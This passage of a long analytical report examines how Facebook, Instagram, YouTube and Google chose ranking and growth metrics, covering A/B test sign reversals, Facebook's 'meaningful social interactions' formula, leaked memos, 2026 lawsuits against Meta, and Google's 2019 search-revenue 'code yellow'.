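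The results of three more experiments changed sign. Sigerson and colleagues list all three, two of which had already appeared in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an earlier industry workshop.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, it was higher than in the control group |
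| Facebook ranked a random group's feeds with fewer quality terms | After a month, activity was higher on most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in a holdout |

The second row is Facebook's "minimum integrity holdout". A quality term is a part of the ranking formula that moves a post up or down regardless of who is viewing it, such as a penalty for clickbait. Removing the penalties for clickbait and "ads farms" had the largest effect. A team that ran a one-month test and used activity as its overall evaluation criterion would have removed them for everyone.

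Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss on their current metrics for a gain that will take two years to appear, particularly when nobody can be sure the gain will come.

These cases are less precise than they may appear in the table. The two workshop papers give no size or margin of error for any of the later results. Facebook probably kept changing its ranking during the two years, so the final gap may partly reflect quality terms added during that time. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, the executive who led the move to watch time, and he had good reason to present it as a long-term success.

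Short-term gains don't always reverse, even for notifications. When Pinterest introduced badges to draw people back to its app, daily active users rose by 7%. In an experiment that ran for over a year, the gain shrank to 2.5% but never became a loss.

### How often the sign changes

Most participants at the 2026 workshop thought that sign reversals were rare, but seemed common in the published literature because they are more interesting to write about. They named three areas where reversals are more likely. One is content quality and relevance, which covers Bing's worse results and all three rows of the table. Another is aggressive monetisation in games, where players pay more for a while and then leave.

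The third is pricing. At Airbnb, the best price for a night depends on how far ahead the guest books. For example, a pricing rule that results in fewer early bookings but more late ones at higher prices would look bad in a short test, because guests would not have made the late bookings yet. Airbnb's experiments on pricing algorithms typically last four months.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, provide the most systematic evidence that reversals are rare. They examined 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 versions against a control. For each version, they used 14 days of data to forecast the average outcome over 63 days. The forecasts would have led to the same decision as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, and never to the launch of a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

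The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed 79% of the time. The published percentages are also inconsistent. About 86.5% of the forecasts were not significant, compared with about 79% of the direct results, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of versions and agreed on at most 92.5%.

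The launch decisions are a better guide. Of the versions a company would have launched based on the forecast, 79% had a significant benefit at 63 days. The forecast identified 65% of all the versions with a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile, because a company would need only about 53% more two-week experiments to make up for the beneficial versions it missed, and shorter tests could free enough capacity for up to 300% more. Their argument assumes that extra ideas are as good as the current ones and cost almost nothing to test.

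The comparison is also easier than one between early and late behaviour, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. A 63-day test would have been too short to show most of the reversals in the table. YouTube reported its recovery at three months, and the Facebook results came after one and two years. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the rest of the effect follows the same curve, a two-week test would measure about 28% of the final effect and a 63-day test about 77%.

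Two other checks had results similar to Netflix's. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they had found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) reports that three common proxies at the video company ShareChat had never contradicted the north star metric in past experiments. But Microsoft's check misses many small reversals because it requires both the early and late results to be significant. The ShareChat study did not compare early results with late ones.

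The tests that last long enough to reveal a reversal are not representative of all tests. Teams usually stop an experiment once it has a large effect in either direction, and companies reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Their conclusion relies heavily on what experienced people remember, and those people could not have noticed reversals in tests that ended after two weeks.

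Even if reversals are rare, there can be many of them. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 tests a year, so a 1% reversal rate would mean more than 250 reversals. Most tests concern things like layouts and small adjustments to a model, where a reversal would be surprising. A company that changes what its ranking rewards is working on content quality or relevance, where the workshop participants expect most of the problems, so the reversal rate across all tests understates the risk of that change.

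### Signals other than engagement

The earlier workshop brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms and former employees of another, to discuss what platforms could add to the objective. They agreed that engagement is a useful signal. Platforms that kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, sometimes for years, found that those users spent less time on the platform and came back less. At Twitter, users with that kind of feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

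The participants also generally believed that adding quality scores raises long-term retention further. Cunningham and colleagues cite the integrity holdout and the YouTube demotion as evidence. Many participants had found that higher-quality posts tend to have lower predicted engagement, especially when the posts are about politics or health, so adding a quality term tends to lower engagement in a short test. Posts that people with different politics all engage with tend to be of higher quality, and platforms can measure this shared engagement without asking anyone to judge the post.

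Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about single posts. One platform reported that its model's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms said that at least one such model predicted retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The wording of a survey also matters, because people give very different answers when asked if a post makes them angry than when asked if it would make other people angry.

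Usually, at most a few percent of users use controls such as "see less like this", but these controls can still be informative. When Facebook added a prediction of who would dismiss a post, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and more people said that posts were worth their time.

Nobody at the workshop had a settled method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Experiments can try only a few of the possible combinations, and user records have the free-time problem. So even companies that want to set their value models by long-term results still depend on somebody's judgement.

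### Whether retention measures what users want

All of this research tests whether a short-term metric predicts a long-term business result. A perfect surrogate index for retention would predict how many people will still use a company's product next year, but it would not measure whether using the product makes their lives better.

The two plausibly go together. Jonathan Stray, who helped organise both workshops, told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. The YouTube and Facebook reversals fit this argument, since in each case the version with better content kept people longer.

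But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users, people keep returning to a feed that is barely better than staying away, so high retention doesn't necessarily mean that they value it highly.

Companies have tried to measure welfare directly, with little success. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions" with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.02 standard deviations. Such an effect is tiny on average, but if it fell entirely on one user in ten, it would be 0.2 standard deviations for those users, which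 is large enough to matter.

Questions about specific experiences are more useful than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to improve overall well-being.

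Longer experiments and better surveys would still miss harm that reaches both the treatment and control groups. If a new ranking formula rewards angry headlines, publishers will write more of them, and users in the control group will read them too. The A/B test would then show little or no difference between the groups.

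## Internal documents and testimony on Facebook and Instagram

Publishers changed what they wrote after Facebook changed its ranking formula in January 2018, and Facebook's researchers noticed. The public learned this in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to Congress and the press. Lawsuits have since made more files and sworn testimony public, mostly about Instagram, which belongs to the same company (renamed Meta in late 2021). For some changes, these sources identify who proposed them, who measured their effects and who made the final decision, details that interviews with engineers and companies' own papers rarely include.

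### Fewer comments and a new goal

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz in the Wall Street Journal, reconstructs the history of the change from internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as the photo and paragraph someone might post when their dog dies, had been declining for years despite everything the company tried. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Teams studied the problem but, as a data scientist wrote in 2020, "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

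In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave product managers a new goal. Until then their job had been to show users relevant posts, and now it was to get friends and relatives to interact more with each other. Zuckerberg cited research that had found passive viewing to be worse for well-being than contact with other people. He warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall, and presented this as a worthwhile sacrifice.

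The fall in comments got much less publicity. In an internal training video, an employee gave both reasons for the change, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. When Republican officials complained in June 2018, Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist, recalled being told a third reason, that the changes would counter misinformation.

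These aims could all have been sincere. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together but no longer understood its own platform well enough to see how the change might backfire. But the aims need different measurements. A company has to ask people whether they feel better, but it can see a fall in comments in its logs, and Facebook built the new objective from those logs.

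### What counted as meaningful

The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points for what people did with a post:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (an emoji such as love or anger), reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

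Comments earned the same points in a quarrel as in a friendly conversation. In the autumn of 2018, a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment was significant and every share had no text, the post earned 16,000 × 30 + 13,000 × 5 = 545,000 points before the multipliers, as many as it would have earned from 545,000 likes alone.

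Facebook used its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric both to rank posts in the feed and to judge whether the new ranking worked. An A/B test could therefore show that the formula produced more MSI, but the company needed another measure to show that the interactions were meaningful.

Facebook had several measures, and they gave conflicting results. In tests from August 2018, time spent was down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments were falling more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Facebook had made progress on the decline in comments, a problem it had said little about, but its holdout survey found no effect on general well-being,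 the problem it had announced it would address.

### Warnings from publishers and parties

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about the post on race. Peretti wrote that MSI ranking was not rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". News videos and articles on self-care were struggling to reach users.

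Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But a team of Facebook's data scientists reached a similar view in a memo that cited the complaints. They described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and blamed the heavy weight given to reshares, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

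Political parties adapted as well. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several countries had told the company. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the new formula had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

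This is adversarial Goodhart, with politicians in place of the people who fish for replies on X. The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone, so the figure is better evidence of why the party changed its tone than of how much. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes themselves could easily account for the rise.

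Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good answer to people blaming MSI for polarisation in general, but it does not address the data scientists' narrower claim that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be more divisive.

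### Downstream MSI and the April 2020 briefing

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. The data scientists later concentrated on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. This raised a post's position in a user's feed if Facebook predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A simplified version is

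score = points expected from this user + P(share) × points expected from later users

Suppose a share of either of the two posts below would bring 20 points from later users.

| | Points from this user | P(share) | Downstream points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's holiday photo | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Angry political post | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The user is more likely to interact with the photo, but the political post ranks first because the score includes a downstream term for what strangers would do with it. Without that term, the photo would score 0.50 and the political post 0.30.

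In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of content. She told colleagues afterwards that he did not think they "could go broad". He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

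In effect, Zuckerberg made MSI a guardrail metric for its own repair. Stepanov's team had found that chasing MSI had a harmful side effect, but could fix it only if MSI did not fall much. Under the classification used for X's weights, this changed the kind of failure. In 2018, the problem was that MSI was a poor proxy for meaningful contact. By April 2020, Zuckerberg had heard about the side effects and wanted to protect the metric anyway, so better measurement alone would not have solved the problem.

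Stepanov's memo is one person's account of a meeting, but she wrote it for colleagues at the time and had no obvious reason to distort what Zuckerberg said. It also leaves unclear how large a trade-off counted as "material" and how much the wider change would have reduced MSI. A short test might have overstated the resulting harm to the business, as the early results of Facebook's integrity holdout did for quality terms.

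The wider change mattered most outside the United States. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal post, announced a one-month test in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. For one group of users, staff planned to remove downstream share MSI from all content, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in those countries. A second group would have a "speed limit" on fast-moving reshares, and a third would have posts at least two reshares from the source ranked lower. Each test group and the control group would include about 1% of users. The team would measure misinformation, inflammatory content, MSI and sessions (the number of times people open the app).

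The team preferred these measures partly because they were easier to defend. They slowed all content that spread in a certain way, so nobody had to judge individual posts. The internal post describes a plan and contains no results, but one employee commented that reshare limits had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering in charge of ranking, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the damage. The team did get several changes approved. The dispute at the April 2020 briefing was about how much engagement Facebook would give up for the team's work.

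In August 2021, more than a year after the briefing, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company now felt that the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics.

### How much an angry face was worth

Facebook did change the points over time. Merrill and Oremus traced the weight of emoji reactions through the leaked files for the Washington Post in October 2021:

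| Date | Angry reaction, in likes | Love and sad reactions, in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed more than once to give anger less weight than the other reactions, but the weights stayed equal until September 2020. After Facebook cut the weight of anger to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active on Facebook as before.

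This improvement had almost no downside, yet Facebook went without it for well over a year after the 2019 finding. The delay is hard to explain as a choice of profit over safety, because it turned out not to protect any profit. Caution about changing a formula that many teams' results depended on may be a better explanation, although nobody has published the reasoning.

Other adjustments were smaller. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, list memos on changes to the MSI metric in 2020, a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait as meaningful, and a discussion of whether a sticker in a comment deserved its points. More than two years after Facebook started ranking by the MSI metric, staff were still working out what "meaningful" should include.

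### Posts that users thought "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried using people's opinions as the label. It asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to rate posts with a large reach as bad. Engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad, and demoted those posts in the feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel described the results in the New York Times in November 2020, the same month the team posted them internally.

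In the first test, the demotion reduced how much of this content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team considered the results good apart from the drop in sessions, and then tested a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in the feed, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

Sessions had the same role here as MSI had in the April briefing. The company was willing to improve the feed by its users' own standard only until they began to visit less. The size of the fall in sessions and the length of the test aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much Facebook would have lost, or whether the loss would have lasted. A cleaner feed might have brought people back after a year, as happened when Facebook sent some users fewer notifications.

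| Decision | Proposed by | Measured by | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the feed by MSI | Unclear | Data scientists | Zuckerberg |
| Drop downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Data scientists | Data scientists | Unclear |
| Drop it for most other posts | Integrity team, through Stepanov | Data scientists, on civic and health posts only | Zuckerberg, who declined |
| Stop counting angry reactions | Staff researchers | Data scientists | Unclear |
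| Demote "bad for the world" posts strongly | Engineers and data scientists | The same team | Unclear; Facebook chose a milder version |

The people who found a problem generally also measured it and proposed a remedy, but someone else decided whether to launch it. Zuckerberg is the only decision-maker named in these accounts, though that may only be because employees were more likely to write down what the chief executive said.

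### Selective documents

On a call with investors in October 2021, Zuckerberg described the coverage as a coordinated effort to "selectively use leaked documents" to give a false picture of the company. Haugen did choose which documents to copy, and reporters chose what to quote from them. Cameron and colleagues call the files they published fragmented, and they withheld two parts of a series on the MSI metric because those parts contained sensitive information about Meta.

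"Is Ranking Good?", a presentation from May 2018, argued that a ranked feed increases use but makes friendship less meaningful, because people lose nothing by adding a friend whose posts the feed will hide. Other employees disagreed in the comments, so a reader who sees the presentation quoted alone might mistake its argument for the company's own conclusion.

Zuckerberg's objection is strongest against claims about frequency. Someone who leaks documents to expose a problem will probably copy more memos about rejected fixes than about approved ones, so the collection can't show how often Facebook put engagement first. The objection is weaker against claims about a specific event. No further document is likely to show that Stepanov never briefed Zuckerberg, though one might show that Zuckerberg had a better reason than the memo records. Claims about effects on users depend on the experiment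 behind the memo, including its size and margin of error, which the published accounts seldom give.

Lawsuits partly correct for this selection, because both sides can call witnesses and question them under oath. But they also introduce another kind of selection, since each side presents the evidence that helps it win.

### Time, sessions and teenagers

Several American states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep teenagers hooked and of misleading the public about the risks. In August 2026, juries in Tennessee and in Oakland, California, were each hearing one of these cases. Both trials dealt with the goals Meta set for its staff.

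The first witness in Oakland was Arturo Béjar, who was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a safety contractor there from 2019 to 2021. According to AP (2026), he testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users the products had and how long they stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," Béjar said. This is the multitask problem, in which bonuses reward the work a company can measure. Meta objected that his opinions went beyond the scope of his work there. He had also left before most of the events that later witnesses described.

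Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Meta's witness, Instagram's top data scientist, testified that the company wanted more sessions by teenagers, not more time in the app. The witness admitted that time had also been rising.

Setting a goal for sessions instead of time makes less difference than it sounds, because total time is the number of sessions multiplied by their average length. If a teenager who opens Instagram eight times a day for five minutes each time starts opening it ten times, their daily total rises from 40 minutes to 50 unless the sessions get shorter. A team could therefore increase teenagers' time substantially without a target for it. The sessions goal might still be better because it doesn't reward keeping someone scrolling at midnight, though it does reward sending a notification that brings them back.

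Béjar also criticised how Meta measured safety. Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm* (2026) reported that he argued the company tracked the prevalence of content that broke its rules rather than how much harm users experienced. He had helped run surveys of teenagers, and he read the jury an email in which he told Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, about a large gap between prevalence and the harm users experienced.

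Both figures can be correct. Suppose one post in 2,000 breaks the rules and each teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. The prevalence is 0.05%, but if the bad posts are spread at random, about 63% of teenagers will see at least one in a given week. Prevalence also leaves out anything that hurts people without breaking a rule. As a guardrail metric, it could stay within its limit even if most users reported a bad experience in a survey.

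Meta's defence in Tennessee was that it had no reason to neglect safety. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports testimony from the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm that protecting children also protects Meta's profits. The employee in the 2018 training video had made the same argument. Béjar told the Oakland jury nearly the opposite, that Meta makes no money from people who step away from the product. Both claims may be true over different periods. A teenager who takes a break tonight costs Meta some advertising revenue immediately, while one who leaves for good after a bad experience costs it more, but that loss comes later and is harder to trace to any decision.

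### The break reminder

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the most specific testimony about a metric. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) compiles his evidence from courtroom reports. One of his first jobs was to find out how many teenagers used "Take a Break", a feature that users had to turn on themselves and that suggests a ten-minute pause after a session passes a set length. About two in every 1,000 teenagers who used Instagram in a given week had taken up its features meant to curb excessive use, a share Volichenko called almost negligible. Fewer than 0.165% had turned the reminder on and then taken a break.

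Someone at Instagram proposed turning on a safety feature for everyone by default, with the option to turn it off. Volichenko testified that the company refused because the trade-off with its core metrics was not desirable. People were afraid that the change would cause large declines in those metrics, and that several levels of managers would have to explain to their superiors why they were "tanking" the numbers.

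The same feature could be acceptable as an option and unacceptable as a default because many more people would use it as a default. Suppose the reminder cuts the time of a teenager who uses it by 20%. With 0.2% of teenagers using it, average time falls by 0.04%, which no team would notice. If half of all teenagers left a default reminder on, average time would fall by 10%. An optional feature lets a company say that it offers protection while its metrics barely change.

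Many teenagers may never have found the setting, so low uptake doesn't show that they dislike reminders. Turning reminders on by default would have shown how teenagers respond to a suggested break, which is one of Kleinberg and colleagues' checks for impulsive use. Instagram's managers seem to have expected many of them to leave in response.

Volichenko described a fear of large declines but no test that had measured them, and the courtroom reports do not identify who made the decision. His account is still useful evidence because it describes how managers can block a change without any executive ordering it, if each of them avoids having to report and explain a fall in the metric.

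### Mosseri and the research

Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018, testified in Oakland on 25 August. Lawyers for the states asked whether employees had kept sensitive research from him to limit his legal exposure. *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Mosseri said he would be surprised if Meta's lawyers had recommended this. He could not recall ever encouraging anyone to bring him less information, and said he wanted to understand how things worked so that he could make informed decisions. He also denied hiding anything from the public about Instagram's safety. Bell (2026) quoted him as saying it was "news to me" that Instagram employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety.

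A day of testimony did not settle whether Mosseri, who had the authority to change Instagram's objective, was missing some of the evidence against it, as the lawyers suggested, or had seen what he needed, as he maintained, and left the objective as it was. Neither would have been easy for Meta to explain, but they call for different remedies.

At an earlier trial in Los Angeles, Mosseri had rejected the word "addiction" and distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", by which he meant spending too much time on Instagram. He also pointed out that users complain when the company removes or changes features. The distinction between addiction and problematic use matters little when judging an objective, because a metric that counts every session as a success includes sessions that users regret, whether or not those users are clinically addicted.

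### The verdicts and where they stand

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, whose lawyers said she had become addicted to social media from the age of six and developed mental health and body image problems as a result. In spring 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their apps and failed to warn of the dangers, and it awarded Kaley and her mother $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

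The jury decided whether the companies were liable for harm to one person. It did not have to decide which metric, weight or feature caused the harm, so the verdict is weak evidence about any particular objective. The verdict does affect how much a wrong objective may cost, because thousands of similar claims are pending.

| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, first plaintiff | Meta and YouTube negligent; $6 million | Meta has appealed |
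| New Mexico, harm to children | $942 million, and an order to change the platforms in the state | Judgment against Meta |
| Tennessee, harm to children | Settlement in August 2026 | Closed |
| Oakland, state attorneys general | $17 billion settlement in August 2026, before a verdict | Approved by the judge |
| New Mexico, statements to the public | 26 statements misleading; $25 billion penalty | Meta expected to appeal |
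| Los Angeles, second plaintiff | Meta settled in October 2026 | Snap left as the only defendant |

The largest penalty concerned Meta's public statements rather than teenagers or ranking weights. New Mexico sued in 2021 over what the company had told the public about access to users' data, hate speech, misinformation and other internal policies. On 25 September 2026 a jury found 26 of the 29 disputed statements misleading. According to Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, the jury multiplied the statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them and arrived at more than 43 million violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. The judge could have imposed about $219 billion but imposed $25 billion.

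Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta had a strong argument for reducing the penalty, because the state did not prove that particular people had seen the statements or relied on them. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the company was confident of winning on appeal. The jury was judging whether Meta had been honest about its policies, so a firm that maximised a harmful metric but described it truthfully would not be liable in this kind of case.

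Meta denied the states' claims in Oakland too, calling them unsubstantiated and saying the attorneys general had no proof that anyone in their states was misled. Little more than a week into the trial, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported the agreement, which also requires new protections for children. Tennessee's case ended the same week with what *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit* (Hall, 2026) described as a record settlement. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled with the second Los Angeles plaintiff in October, during jury selection.

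A settlement also stops the evidence from coming out. Zuckerberg was due to testify in Oakland and never did. The jurors who had heard Volichenko describe the break reminder did not have to decide whether they believed him. At the hearing where she approved the agreement, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

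## Internal documents on Google Search and Amazon's product ranking

The American government's antitrust trial against Google over its search engine, in autumn 2023, made some of the company's executives' emails public. In them, people responsible for advertising revenue press the teams behind Search and the Chrome browser for more queries. Amazon's retail executives reportedly had a similar dispute with the engineers who ranked its products. Much less evidence of that dispute is public, and most of it comes from anonymous staff or from a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

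### Google's code yellow

At Google, a "code yellow" marks a problem that staff must treat as urgent. On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, from the ads group, and a colleague called one because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well behind plan. Their announcement, in Fisher and Dischler's *CONFIDENTIAL: Search revenue code yellow*, gave three causes: queries were growing more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers; changes that would raise revenue were launching late; and some advertisers were weak. Dischler wanted the Search and Chrome teams to find out urgently what had happened to the queries. The announcement also included a request to keep the news private, because Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

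Search revenue is the number of queries multiplied by the average revenue per query. Nick Fox, Search's head of product, compared Google to a factory where the ads team was responsible for the price of the widgets and Search for the quantity. He thought the ads team felt it was doing all it could on price while Search was doing too little on quantity.

Fox made the comparison in an email thread that ended on 6 February 2019 with *Re: Getting ridiculous*, an email from Ben Gomes, then the head of Search. The thread began five days earlier, when finance staff wanted Search to raise its targets by three or four million daily users to match the revenue plan. Shashi Thakur, who led much of Search's engineering, refused. Thakur wrote that the ads team could adjust a model to produce a given amount of revenue, but that Search had no such control over how many people used it.

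In 2019, the goals that Google circulates to its staff included a 2% increase in "commercial" queries. Thakur said the figure reflected the size of the opportunity, and that nobody had worked out which projects would add up to it.

### Why a count of queries is ambiguous

Thakur's deeper objection was that better search can mean fewer queries. Someone who finds the answer at once has no reason to search again. The total is

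queries = needs × queries per need

where a need is one thing a person wants to find out. These invented figures show how the total can mislead:

| | Needs | Queries per need | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search today | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| People use it for more things | 120 | 1.5 | 180 |
| Answers improve | 110 | 1.2 | 132 |
| Spelling correction breaks | 95 | 1.8 | 171 |

A team that judged its launches by total queries would reject the better answers and keep the broken spelling correction. The bug at Bing did raise queries by making results worse. Thakur expected better answers to bring people back with more needs, and eventually more queries. In the example, needs would have to reach 125 before total queries returned to 150, which might take longer than the year Google had set for its goal.

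On 4 February the 2% growth figure was removed from the company's goals at the request of a colleague, Ellen West, who feared that a leak would create expectations among investors. The revised goal called for more "diversity of user journeys" and left the metric for later. Thakur still expected to agree on a private query goal with the ads team, so staff who read only the circulated version would not have known about it.

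Fox asked why Search had moved away from the 2%, and proposed counting only launches meant to raise queries. Changes that helped people finish sooner would then not count against the goal. Thakur replied that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same users. Under Fox's rule, Search could also meet its growth goal in a year when total queries fell.

Gomes, who had been in the thread since its first day, emailed his view on the morning of 6 February. He thought it was good to aspire to more queries and more users, but that Search was "getting too close to the money". He thought Search could help investigate lost queries but should not help with lost revenue. He also wrote that he "could be persuaded either way", so his objection was less firm than it sounds when people quote only the line about money.

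### More queries from Chrome

The code yellow ended in March, in its seventh week, after the ads team met its targets. Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of ads, told Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had fixed the revenue, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). The ads team had closed the gap by raising RPM, the revenue per thousand queries. But queries were still weak, and Raghavan said the full year would need "drastic steps on the query side".

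Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, which the Department of Justice's list of trial exhibits (2023) dates to 23 March. He wrote that Search could easily increase the number of queries for a while in ways that were bad for users. His examples, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), included turning off spelling correction and ranking improvements. He also warned that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric", even if everyone agreed not to make such changes.

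A dispute over Chrome that spring shows what such an effect might look like. Seven months earlier, Chrome had made a change to its address bar that reduced queries, and every team involved, including ads, had approved it. By the end of April 2019 the teams were discussing whether to undo it. Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, argued against doing so in the thread that became Dischler's *Re: Important SQV Update*. He wrote that everyone agreed the old version was worse for users, and offered other changes that would raise queries. Fox accepted that the newer version was better but doubted that it mattered much to people's overall experience of Chrome, whereas the revenue involved was large.

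Dischler tried again on 3 May, arguing that without more queries the sales team would miss its quota for a second quarter in a row and investors would punish the company. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked. He suggested undoing the change after all, or making small adjustments such as adding more space around the search box on a new tab. He said he had held back because he did not want to poison any team's culture.

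The thread ends without a decision, and the percentages are redacted in the published copy. But Sabharwal had already conceded that, knowing what it now knew, the Chrome team would probably not have launched the change until it could balance it with others that raised queries. So even if nobody broke spelling correction, the query count could still affect what users got, by delaying a change that its makers considered better for them.

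### Google's account of the emails

Gomes testified for Google. He said he had written his email at six in the morning, in a moment of frustration about one particular goal, and that he had never liked queries as a measure of growth. He denied that ads and Search had different incentives, saying both wanted to keep users for the long run. He also said he would never have considered the harmful steps in his draft, which he did not believe he had sent.

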